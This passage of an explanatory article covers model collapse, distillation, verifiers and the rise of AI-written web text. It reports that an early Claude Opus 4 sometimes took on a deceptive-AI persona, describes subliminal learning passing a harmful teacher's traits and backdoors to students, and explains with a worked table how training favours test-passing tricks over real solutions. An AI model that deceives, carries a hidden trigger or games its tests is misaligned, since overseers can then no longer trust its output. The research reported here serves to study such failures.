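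Shabgahi and colleagues report that models using truncated cross-entropy tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began. Parker (2026) gives the same figure in a news article, *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, and reports that the method has since appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*.

The 2.3 figure comes from repeated fine-tuning, and the point at which collapse "begins" depends on how much decline the researchers allow. It therefore doesn't show that a developer who would otherwise stop at 30% synthetic text can safely use 69%. The researchers also kept training the same model from one stage to the next, so the method may have helped partly by reducing the forgetting that repeated training causes.

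Truncated cross-entropy also doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones. If a synthetic text contains a false claim that the model does not expect, the model still learns from it. Catching such errors requires a verifier, and Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Model Collapse* that even an imperfect one can prevent collapse.

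## How models pass habits and errors to other models

A verifier can reject false statements, but it usually misses habits that nobody thought to check for. A model trained on another model's output can pick up such habits along with the skills its developers wanted. The model that generates the data is called the *teacher*, and the model trained on that data is the *student*. The teacher may be an earlier version of the same model.

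### Goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. While checking the model for verbal tics, the company found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the habit began and spread.

The number of goblin mentions didn't seem alarming until it rose again with GPT-5.4. Most were in responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in others.

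OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful, nerdy answers, but the reward also favoured mentions of creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, it tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words.

The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. The same parameters produce every personality, so a habit learned in one setting can carry over to others. OpenAI describes a loop that can then strengthen it:

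1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to mention goblins.
3. The model mentions goblins more often in the answers it generates during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for fine-tuning.
5. Fine-tuning makes the model even more likely to mention goblins.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered out training examples that contained the creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. Its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex,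 its coding agent, to suppress these mentions. The instruction only hides the habit, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the recycled examples, so it's unclear how much they contributed. The faulty reward may also have affected GPT-5.5 directly.

### Were the goblins a case of model collapse?

The goblin case is a documented feedback loop in a widely used product. A model's output became training data and probably strengthened a habit already present in that output. But most of the eight definitions of model collapse don't fit the case. There is no sign that the model's answers became less varied overall or that it lost rare knowledge. If anything, a rare word became too common. The habit also came from a misdirected reward, whereas sampling error alone would not change a word's average frequency.

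The strictest definition of model collapse, which counts any avoidable rise in test loss, might barely apply. Suppose people would write "goblin" at certain points in a text 1 time in 10,000, and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The model's average loss at those points would be only about 0.0007 higher than it should be. Employees and users noticed the goblins long before a test of average loss would have detected them.

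Anthropic found a different inherited habit in an early version of Claude Opus 4, according to a company explanation quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. The model sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI, probably because it had trained on published transcripts from Anthropic's research on deception. Anthropic mostly corrected this by training it to answer the same prompts the way an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, would have. According to Willison, the company also began adding machine-readable markers to the transcripts it publishes so developers can exclude them from future training data.

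### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Filtering out a word such as "goblin" works only if the habit is visible in the training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a preference from data that seem unrelated to it. They called this *subliminal learning*, and *Nature* published their study in April 2026.

In their best-known experiment, researchers instructed GPT-4.1 that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any reference to owls from the lists and used them to fine-tune a second copy of the model, the "student", which had never received the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls more than 60% of the time, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. A control student, trained on lists from a copy of the model without the instruction, named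 owls 12% of the time, so training on number lists in general does not explain the higher rate.

Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning. They also trained a teacher to behave harmfully. Its student learned only from filtered numbers, yet recommended eliminating humanity as the best way to end suffering.

The teacher and student started as copies of the same base model. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, the effect did not appear when they started from different models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that telling a model it loves cats has much the same effect as adding a fixed set of values, called a *steering vector*, to its internal activity. The vector makes the model favour cats but also slightly changes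 which numbers it writes. A student with the same starting parameters can predict those numbers better by learning a similar vector, which also makes it favour cats. In a different model, a preference for cats would affect the numbers differently, so imitating the lists would not produce that preference.

Their experiments support this explanation. When they removed the vector from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers, nearly all the effect on the student disappeared. The explanation also predicts which preferences will transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector to one model never made it name the animal, and students of that model did not pick up the preference either.

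### How robust is subliminal learning?

Other researchers have reproduced the effect, but its strength varies with the preference, the type of data and the model. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and added new preferences. After training on numbers from a teacher instructed to love Donald Trump, the student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But students of teachers that had a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals. Lists of chess moves had a weaker effect than numbers, and Ministral-8B showed almost no effect from either.

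Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish lists of numbers from a teacher model with a preference for pandas from the control's lists. It did barely better than chance, scoring 0.53 where guessing scores 0.5.

Subliminal learning also depends on the training method. Most experiments on open models use *LoRA*, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest with a moderate number of additional parameters and vanished when they trained all of the model's parameters. Subliminal learning may matter less, then, to developers who retrain whole models. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it's unclear whether this limit applies to the original GPT-4.1 results. The effect also depended on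 context. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training, but in 13% when the researchers left those instructions out.

A model can also pass on a preference through ordinary language. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed a teacher model to love dolphins, had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, and used a second model to reject paraphrases that changed the meaning. A student model trained on the paraphrases named dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a control did. The increase was 18 points even when the sentences insulted dolphins, for example by calling them "vicious bullies". The results for eagles were similar, but the effects for elephants and wolves were small, and the effect for owls could have been due to chance.

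Researchers have since extended the effect beyond preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students became better at counting letters and also acquired a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. It adds that the results are sensitive to the exact set-up. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences passed through eight more kinds of task, and describes a method that blocks the transfer without making the student worse at its task.

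### Traits that pass through correct answers

Developers train models on other models' answers to questions more often than on lists of random numbers, and such answers may pass on habits even when the models don't share a base model. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one that tended to accept the risk of harm when a business goal conflicted with people's safety and one that tended to avoid it. Both then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers.

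They trained smaller models on these answers and tested them on workplace dilemmas that were not in the training data. A student based on Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 59% of cases if its teacher was cautious, and in 31% if its teacher was not. For Granite-4.1-8B, a model from IBM, the figures were 52% and 28%. Ministral-8B, which barely responded to the numbers and chess moves, also shifted towards its teacher's behaviour.

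The difference came partly from the roughly 2% of positions in the answers where the two teachers would have continued differently, often with ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving those positions out of training cut the gap between the Granite students from 23 points to 10, and between the Qwen students from 28 to 20. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not reduce the gap. Later safety training made students more cautious, but those with the harm-accepting teacher remained less cautious than students of the ordinary Qwen3-32B.

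These results don't apply to every pair of models. Teachers based on a Mistral model had weaker effects, and the Granite students hardly differed. The students' willingness to answer harmful requests also didn't consistently follow their teachers'. Tang and Yen deliberately created the contrast between the teachers, so two ordinary teachers would probably produce students that differed less.

### When many models learn from one another

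A developer may unintentionally train a model on the output of other companies' models. DeepSeek says it added no synthetic data to the web pages and e-books it used to pretrain its V3 model. But Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company's admission that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples to train its R1 model.

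Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) trained two copies of a small Llama model to see what such exchanges do over time (*What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*). Half of each copy's original data came from a shared collection of books. The other half was private, with science questions for one copy and school maths problems for the other. In each of 15 rounds, each model trained on some mixture of its own original data and a pool of text that the two had generated. The table shows their test loss.

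| Model and test | At the start | After 15 rounds, no synthetic data | After 15 rounds, half synthetic | After 15 rounds, all synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Maths model on maths | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model on maths | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Maths model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

When half the training data was synthetic, each model improved a lot at the other's subject and hardly got worse at its own. The synthetic text gave each model new information, drawn from private data that only the other had seen. Experiments with a single model cannot show this benefit. It may be larger here than on the web, because the researchers prompted the models with questions from the private datasets, which kept the synthetic text on topic.

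The models' answers also became more alike. On a scale where 1 indicates identical meaning, the similarity of their answers to science questions rose from 0.73 to 0.88 when half the training data was synthetic, but fell to 0.70 when none was. Some of this similarity is desirable, since models that can answer a science question should give similar answers. On the book passages, which usually have no single right continuation, similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.64 with half synthetic data. But it also rose to 0.59 without synthetic data, so most of the increase probably came from training repeatedly on the same books.

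In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) asked whether it is better to give all the data to one model or divide it among several. They split a collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. After each round, they pooled everything the models had written, shuffled it and divided it equally for the next round. The total amount of text stayed the same.

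A single model did best at first because it had the most real text to train on, but it then deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 models started badly and improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, groups of four had the lowest perplexity. With a larger model, the best group size rose to 16, the largest tested. Adding 10% real text in each round helped the single model most and narrowed the differences between group sizes, but the best group size still rose with the number of rounds.

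This is weaker evidence for variety than it first appears. Each of the 16 models was trained on a sixteenth of the text, so synthetic data could change it less in any one round. Hodel and West agree that this explains part of the result, though their further tests suggest it does not explain all of it. The models also differed only in which random portion of Wikipedia they were trained on. Pooling cannot remove a bias that all the models share. Commercial models may share many biases, since Vu and colleagues list GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi among the model families trained partly on Common Crawl.

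### Why developers train on other models' output anyway

Training a small model (the student) on the answers of a larger one (the teacher) is called *distillation*. It is a standard way to make a cheaper model, and it often works very well. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) explains that a student can even do better than it would have with the original data, because an accurate teacher removes noise from that data.

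In the earlier house-price example, the teacher learned from 111 real sales and has an average squared error of 0.1. A student trained on 20 real sales would have an error of about 1.1, because 20 noisy prices are too few to estimate the effects of 10 features accurately. If the student instead trains on the teacher's predictions for those 20 houses, without added noise, it recovers the teacher's rule exactly and has the same error of 0.1. More of the teacher's predictions would not lower that error, whereas training on 10,000 real sales would lower it to about 0.001. Distillation is therefore most useful when the teacher is much more accurate than a student trained on the available real data would be.

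Larger teacher models do not always produce better students, and a teacher's accuracy does not reliably predict its student's quality, according to evidence cited in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026). *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) also found that if developers had only partly removed a bias from the teacher, the student might amplify what was left.

Distillation can also improve some behaviours while making others worse. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from reasoning teachers with ordinary chat models. On harmless prompts, the distilled models produced slightly more toxic text, and they produced stereotypes 10.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the chat models. But the distilled models leaked private information less often, partly because they refused more requests.

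These problems are a reason to test for inherited traits rather than abandon distillation, since the students in Tang and Yen's main experiment did improve on exam questions, even in subjects they had not trained on. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model generated each dataset and testing that model directly, because inspecting the data may reveal nothing. A knowledge test alone would have missed the difference between Tang and Yen's two teachers. Both scored between 74% and 75%, but on the workplace dilemmas one avoided harm 56% of the time and the other 25%.

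## Checking synthetic data against an outside test

Before training on a model's output, developers often filter it with a *verifier*, which is a test, program or person that accepts or rejects each example. With a good verifier, the accepted examples can be much better than the model's average output, so the model can improve by training on its own answers.

### How selection adds information

Suppose a model answers 40% of maths questions correctly, and a verifier accepts 95% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. If the model writes 10,000 answers, 4,000 are right and 6,000 are wrong. The verifier accepts 3,800 of the right ones and 600 of the wrong ones, so about 86% of the accepted answers are right.

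The verifier's decisions add information about which answers are right. The model could already write right answers but could not identify them. Before the check, the odds that an answer was right were 2 to 3. The verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so acceptance multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, which makes them 19 to 3. A verifier that accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate would leave the odds unchanged, however many answers it rejected.

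Feng and colleagues measured how much better a model can be at producing right answers than at picking them out. They trained a small model to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, a standard problem in linear algebra, and had it produce 50 candidate answers to each problem. For 60.4% of problems, at least one candidate was within 1% of the truth. The candidate the model rated most probable was within 1% for only 19.2% of problems, slightly fewer than when the model gave a single answer (20.2%).

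### What selection does to hard questions

An average of 40% can hide large differences between questions. Suppose half the questions are easy and the model gets 78% of them right, while the other half are hard and it gets 2% right. The same verifier then accepts these answers:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Right answers accepted | 3,705 | 95 | 3,800 |
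| Wrong answers accepted | 110 | 490 | 600 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 97% | 16% | 86% |

Hard questions made up half of the original set but account for only 13% of the accepted answers, and most of those answers are wrong. A perfect verifier would remove the wrong answers but make the accepted set even less varied, because only 100 of its 4,000 answers would be to hard questions. Selection can therefore shrink the tail of the distribution even when the verifier makes no errors.

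Developers can compensate by having the model attempt hard questions more often and by limiting how many answers they keep for each easy one. But in about 53 attempts at a hard question, the verifier accepts about one right answer and five wrong ones. For 86% of the accepted answers to hard questions to be right, the verifier would have to accept only about 0.3% of wrong answers instead of 10%.

### How good a verifier must be

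Feng and colleagues derived a threshold for how often the generating model can be wrong before selection fails:

*p*\* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

Here φ is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and ψ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. For the verifier in the example, *p*\* is 1/(1 + 0.10/0.95), or about 0.905. At this error rate, right and wrong answers are equally common in the accepted set. The model's overall error rate of 60% is well below the threshold, but its 98% error rate on hard questions is above it.

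The theorem applies to simple yes-or-no classification with unlimited synthetic data. A model trained on the accepted examples classifies perfectly if the error rate is below *p*\* and gets every example wrong if it is above. Without a verifier, the threshold is 0.5. These results depend on the errors being random, so that a majority of correct labels outweighs them. With limited data, the results are less clear-cut. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations with a weak verifier, training on about 10,000 accepted examples worked better than training on more.

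They also tested the idea on the eigenvalue problem. Without a verifier, a new model trained on 10 million synthetic answers did worse than the model that wrote them, which had trained on only 200,000 real examples. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. Even a poor verifier helped. The new model overtook the old one at a *p*\* of about 0.65, which corresponds to accepting every right answer and about 54% of the wrong ones. The old model was wrong about 80% of the time, so the theorem would have required a *p*\* of 0.80. The actual threshold may have been lower because wrong eigenvalues can err in many directions and partly cancel out, whereas a wrong yes-or-no answer is always the opposite of the right one.

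A more capable model is not always a better verifier. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 summarise news articles and then used three methods to select summaries for training. They judged the results by how many words a summary shared with one written by a professional.

- When they kept the eighth of the summaries closest to the professional ones, the new model did better than a model trained on all the professional summaries.
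- When Llama 3 made the selection, the result was about the same as choosing at random, although Llama 3 was better at writing summaries.
- When Llama 2 chose the summaries it found most predictable, the new model did better than the one that had written them.

In the last result, additional articles gave Llama 2 new information from outside. It had originally trained on only an eighth of the articles but chose from summaries of all of them. Feng and colleagues also suggest that it favoured examples that were easy to learn.

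### When the verifier is slightly wrong

A model trained repeatedly on examples selected by a verifier learns the verifier's systematic errors. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a verifier that accepts an example if it is close enough to the verifier's own estimate of the truth. The paper proves that, for linear regression, the model converges to that estimate. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges, but not the estimate it converges to.

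Suppose an extra bedroom really adds $20,000 to the price of a house, but the verifier's estimate is $22,000. A model that starts at $30,000 will improve for many rounds as it approaches $22,000, but one that starts at $20,500 will get worse. Early improvement is therefore weak evidence that further rounds will help.

The early improvement can still be large. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own pictures. The digits degraded badly without a verifier, but with one they ended up looking about as good as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images.

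### Curation by preference

People who share their favourite AI pictures also act as verifiers, though they don't check for accuracy. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, and users enlarge the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues published an early analysis of what happens when models train on such choices, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024).

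They gave each picture *x* a reward *r*(*x*), a number that describes how much people like it. If users choose from a large number of pictures, the share of each kind changes in every round as follows:

new share = old share × *e*^*r*(*x*) / (average of *e*^*r* over all pictures)

Training a model on pictures that people have chosen has the same effect as preference training, although the model isn't given the reward directly. Ferbach and colleagues proved that if each model trains only on chosen pictures, the average reward rises to its maximum and the variance of the reward falls to zero. The pictures can then differ only in ways that don't affect how much people like them.

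Even a mild preference has a large effect over time. Suppose a model draws sunsets and portraits equally often, and users shown one of each choose the sunset 60% of the time. If users always choose between two random pictures, and each new model draws sunsets as often as users chose them in the previous round, sunsets make up 55% of the chosen pictures after one round and 89% after ten.

Ferbach and colleagues tested this on a generator trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object. In each round they generated 50,000 pictures and used a reward to select 2,500 to keep. When the reward favoured aeroplanes, the generator ended up producing almost nothing else. They also tried a reward that favoured pictures an image classifier could identify with confidence, whatever the object. The proportions of the ten kinds still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident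 about some than others. When two thirds of the training data were real photographs, the proportions stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

Later work makes preference look less reliable as a check. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model from people who deliberately chose misleading examples. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops the assumption that users' preferences stay fixed and analyses how those preferences and the model can change each other.

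### Tasks with an answer that can be checked

The results of some tasks can be judged without relying on taste. The rules of chess determine who won, and a computer can run a program to see whether it returns the right result. Developers use such tasks for *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program scores the model's answers by checking whether they are right. The model can keep learning from new attempts because something outside the model checks each one.

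No program can determine whether a poem is moving or whether someone should change careers. A program can partly check a summary by counting the words it shares with a good one, but a summary can share most of those words and still get the main fact wrong. Physicians can correct AI-written discharge summaries, but far more slowly than a model can write them. Developers often use another model as the judge for such tasks, which costs little but may introduce that model's biases.

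Proof checkers are among the strictest verifiers. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language, so that a computer can check every step. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes a model that learned to prove school competition problems in Lean. According to the company's account, quoted in the forum post *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems*, each new proof became training data, which helped the model prove harder statements.

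### Mathematics in 2026

AI models now prove research-level results, and checking the proofs by hand is slow. When OpenAI released its attempts at ten research problems in February 2026, *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that such proofs were hard to verify without expert review.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Fewer than one problem in ten therefore led to a published result.

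Only around 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, which lets a computer check the proof, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. A proof checker catches this kind of mistake because the steps after a wrong sign no longer follow.

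These results show how useful proof checkers are for testing a model's output, but they are not evidence about how OpenAI trained the model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computing effort per result and describes the Lean proofs, but does not describe the training method.

Even a perfect proof checker confirms only the statement it receives. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false in Lean, because it covers all natural numbers and Lean counts zero as one of them (0³ + 0³ = 0³). Lean would reject any proof of this false statement, so the mistake would be discovered, but a mistake that made the statement easier to prove than the intended one might go unnoticed.

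In the October release, the Lean code for about 38 of 290 theorems did not state the manuscript's main result, and OpenAI had not said that it did. For example, one manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Someone who sorted the manuscripts by whether they came with accepted Lean code would wrongly count such a paper as fully checked.

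Checking only part of a manuscript can settle its main claim. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six manuscripts on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to which any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also have the standard sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, and one is enough to disprove the conjecture. The proof does not establish the manuscripts' broader claims, such as that infinitely many counterexamples exist.

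### Code models that review their own code

Code seems well suited to outside checks, but AI tools increasingly review code as well as write it. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) tested what happens if a model chooses which of its own programs to train on. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the same model trained on the selection.

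The outside filters accepted programs that compiled, or programs that were neither very short nor very repetitive. The self-review filters kept the quarter of programs that the model found most predictable, or the quarter that it most strongly rated "good" rather than "bad". The table shows how often each model solved a problem from HumanEval+, a standard programming test, on a single attempt. For each type of filter, it shows the version that scored best.

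| Model | Before | After five rounds, no filter | After five rounds, outside filter | After five rounds, self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion) | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| StarCoder2 (3 billion) | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama (7 billion) | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model got much worse under every filter. Self-review gave the best final score for three of the four models, although Song and colleagues conclude that stable training requires outside verification. On a second set of problems, StarCoder2 and Code Llama did better with no filter than with either filter in the table.

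The outside filters were weak because none of them tested whether a program did what the task asked. A program that prints "hello" instead of sorting a list still compiles. Song and colleagues also ran 500 programs from a model that had trained for ten rounds with the compilation filter. They counted 89.4% as passing, but most of these had stopped because a software library was missing. Only 11.4% ran without error.

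The study is therefore good evidence that weak checks, whether from the model or from outside, do not prevent decline. It does not show how well a strong outside check, such as running each program against a set of tests, would work. Some of the decline may also come from forgetting, since the researchers kept training the same model on new synthetic programs without the original data.

Self-review can fail if a model gives the same score to everything it is likely to write, because filtering by that score leaves the training data unchanged. Song and colleagues report signs of this with the "good" or "bad" filter, where the model's scores for its own programs rose while the programs became less correct. A fixed outside test applies the same standard even as the model gets worse.

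### How training finds the gaps in a test

A strong verifier can become weak during training, because selection favours anything that passes, including tricks that the verifier's designers did not foresee. For example, tests for a program cover a limited number of inputs, so a program can pass by recognising those inputs and returning stored answers, without solving the problem.

Suppose a model tries to solve a task properly in 999 of 1,000 attempts and succeeds in 10% of them. In the remaining attempt it uses the trick, which always passes. Selection multiplies the share of each approach by its pass rate, so the odds of using the trick rise tenfold in every round. If proper attempts do not improve, the result is:

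| Rounds of selection | Attempts that use the trick | Attempts that pass the tests | Attempts that really solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 1% | 11% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 9% | 18% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 50% | 55% | 5% |
| 4 | 91% | 92% | 0.9% |

In practice, proper attempts would probably improve too, which would slow the trick's spread. But a developer who looked only at the pass rate would see excellent progress while the model became almost useless. OpenAI's reward for playful answers had a similar flaw, since mentioning a goblin could raise an answer's score without improving the answer.

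The formula from Feng and colleagues requires φ and ψ, which a developer can estimate by independently checking a sample of answers. In this example, the verifier accepts only about 0.1% of wrong programs at the start, so *p*\* is 0.999. After four rounds it accepts 92% of them, and *p*\* has fallen to 0.52, barely better than having no verifier. This happens because the model's mistakes change while the tests stay the same. Developers therefore need to measure a verifier again after each round, using tests that played no part in the selection.

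## AI-written text on the web and the forecast of collapse

Developers who generate their own training data can test it before they use it. They have much less control over the text that other people's models put on the web. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues asked what would happen to future GPT models once language models had written much of the text online. Popular accounts have since turned that question into a forecast:

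1. AI text is filling the web.
2. Developers train on it because they cannot tell it from human text.
3. It displaces human text.
4. Each generation of models will therefore be worse than the last.

In July 2026, the Chinese technology site TMTPost published a strong version of the forecast in *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are buying up old books in bulk"). According to the article, collapse is a mathematical necessity, and buying old books only delays it.

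### How much of the web is AI text?

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI authorship in 10% of the English-language pages it sampled from the July 2026 Common Crawl snapshot. The researchers drew 10,000 pages at random from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. A detector called Open Pangram scored each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and they counted any page that scored at least 0.2. The count therefore includes pages that a person wrote and an AI model substantially edited.

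Many of the other pages are older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after its release in November 2022, the figure was 35%. But only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, and Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random sample. News sites and blogs usually date their pages, while a plumber's home page often has no date. If the publishers of dated pages use AI more than others do, 35% is too high for new pages in general. The 10% and 35% figures would both fit the whole web if about 29% of its pages (0.10/0.35) were newer than ChatGPT, but Pew could not check this without dates for most pages.

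The detector also makes mistakes. It flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, when there was very little AI text. Pew compared it with a commercial detector from the same company, and the two agreed on 96% of pages. Because most pages are human-written, much of that agreement could arise by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tried to correct for such errors. They analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages and estimated that 24% contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. For English pages alone, the estimate was 32.8%, about three times Pew's figure.

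| Type of site | Bestvater and colleagues, English pages, 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, all languages, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Correcting for the detector's errors explains only a small part of this gap. The basic correction is

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

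Open Pangram detected 72% of the fully AI-written English texts in one benchmark. Correcting Pew's 10% for that detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 1% gives (0.10 − 0.01)/(0.72 − 0.01), or about 13%.

The rest of the gap probably comes from how the two teams used the detector. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and their settings flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, compared with Pew's 1%. They subtracted these false alarms statistically, but the looser settings may also pick up lighter AI editing. They added a second detector, Binoculars, as a check on the first, Open Pangram. Their model implies that Binoculars flagged human and AI web pages at nearly the same rate, so their estimate depends mostly on Open Pangram.

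It's therefore safer to say that AI has written or edited between a tenth and a third of English-language pages than to rely on either figure. The studies all show that the share is rising and that government and university sites have much less AI text than commercial ones, though Pew's .gov figure rests on only about five flagged pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share across the web grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

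### What AI text has changed so far

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers only new websites, using monthly Internet Archive samples of English-language pages from August 2022 to May 2025. It classified about 35% of the sites that were new in the first half of 2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew notes that this matches its own 35%, but Pew's figure covers all dated pages since ChatGPT's release. The two figures are also not independent, since both come from Pangram detectors.

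The researchers then tested six common fears about AI text by checking whether a measure of each feared effect rose or fell with the amount of AI text in the monthly samples.

| Fear | Measure | Correlation with AI text | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer distinct ideas | Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | Yes |
| Artificial cheerfulness | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | Yes |
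| More false claims | Share of claims that fact-checkers refuted | −0.19 | No |
| Fewer links to sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | No |
| More padding | How far software can compress the text | −0.02 | No |
| One uniform style | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | No |

The four negative results do not rule out these effects. With only 33 monthly samples, a correlation weaker than about 0.34 would not count as significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest change in style. The positive results are also inconclusive, because AI text increased throughout the period and will therefore correlate with anything else that changed steadily.

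In a more convincing direct comparison, AI pages were 33% more similar in meaning to one another than human pages were, and their average positive-tone score was about twice as high. The similarity matters more to a developer than the tone, because it means that a billion words of AI text probably cover fewer ideas than the same amount of human text.

### Can developers tell AI text apart?

Developers don't train on everything they download. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, describes in *FineWeb* (2024) how it filtered Common Crawl into a public training set of 15 trillion tokens. To make a smaller version, FineWeb-Edu, it used Meta's Llama 3 to score about 500,000 pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to predict those scores. Keeping only the pages that the classifier scored at least 3 out of 5 removed 92% of the text.

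Models trained on the smaller set did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. An even stricter cut-off improved those results further but significantly lowered scores on two tests of everyday common sense. Quality filters can therefore reduce variety themselves. They also select pages by how good the writing appears, so fluent AI text can pass.

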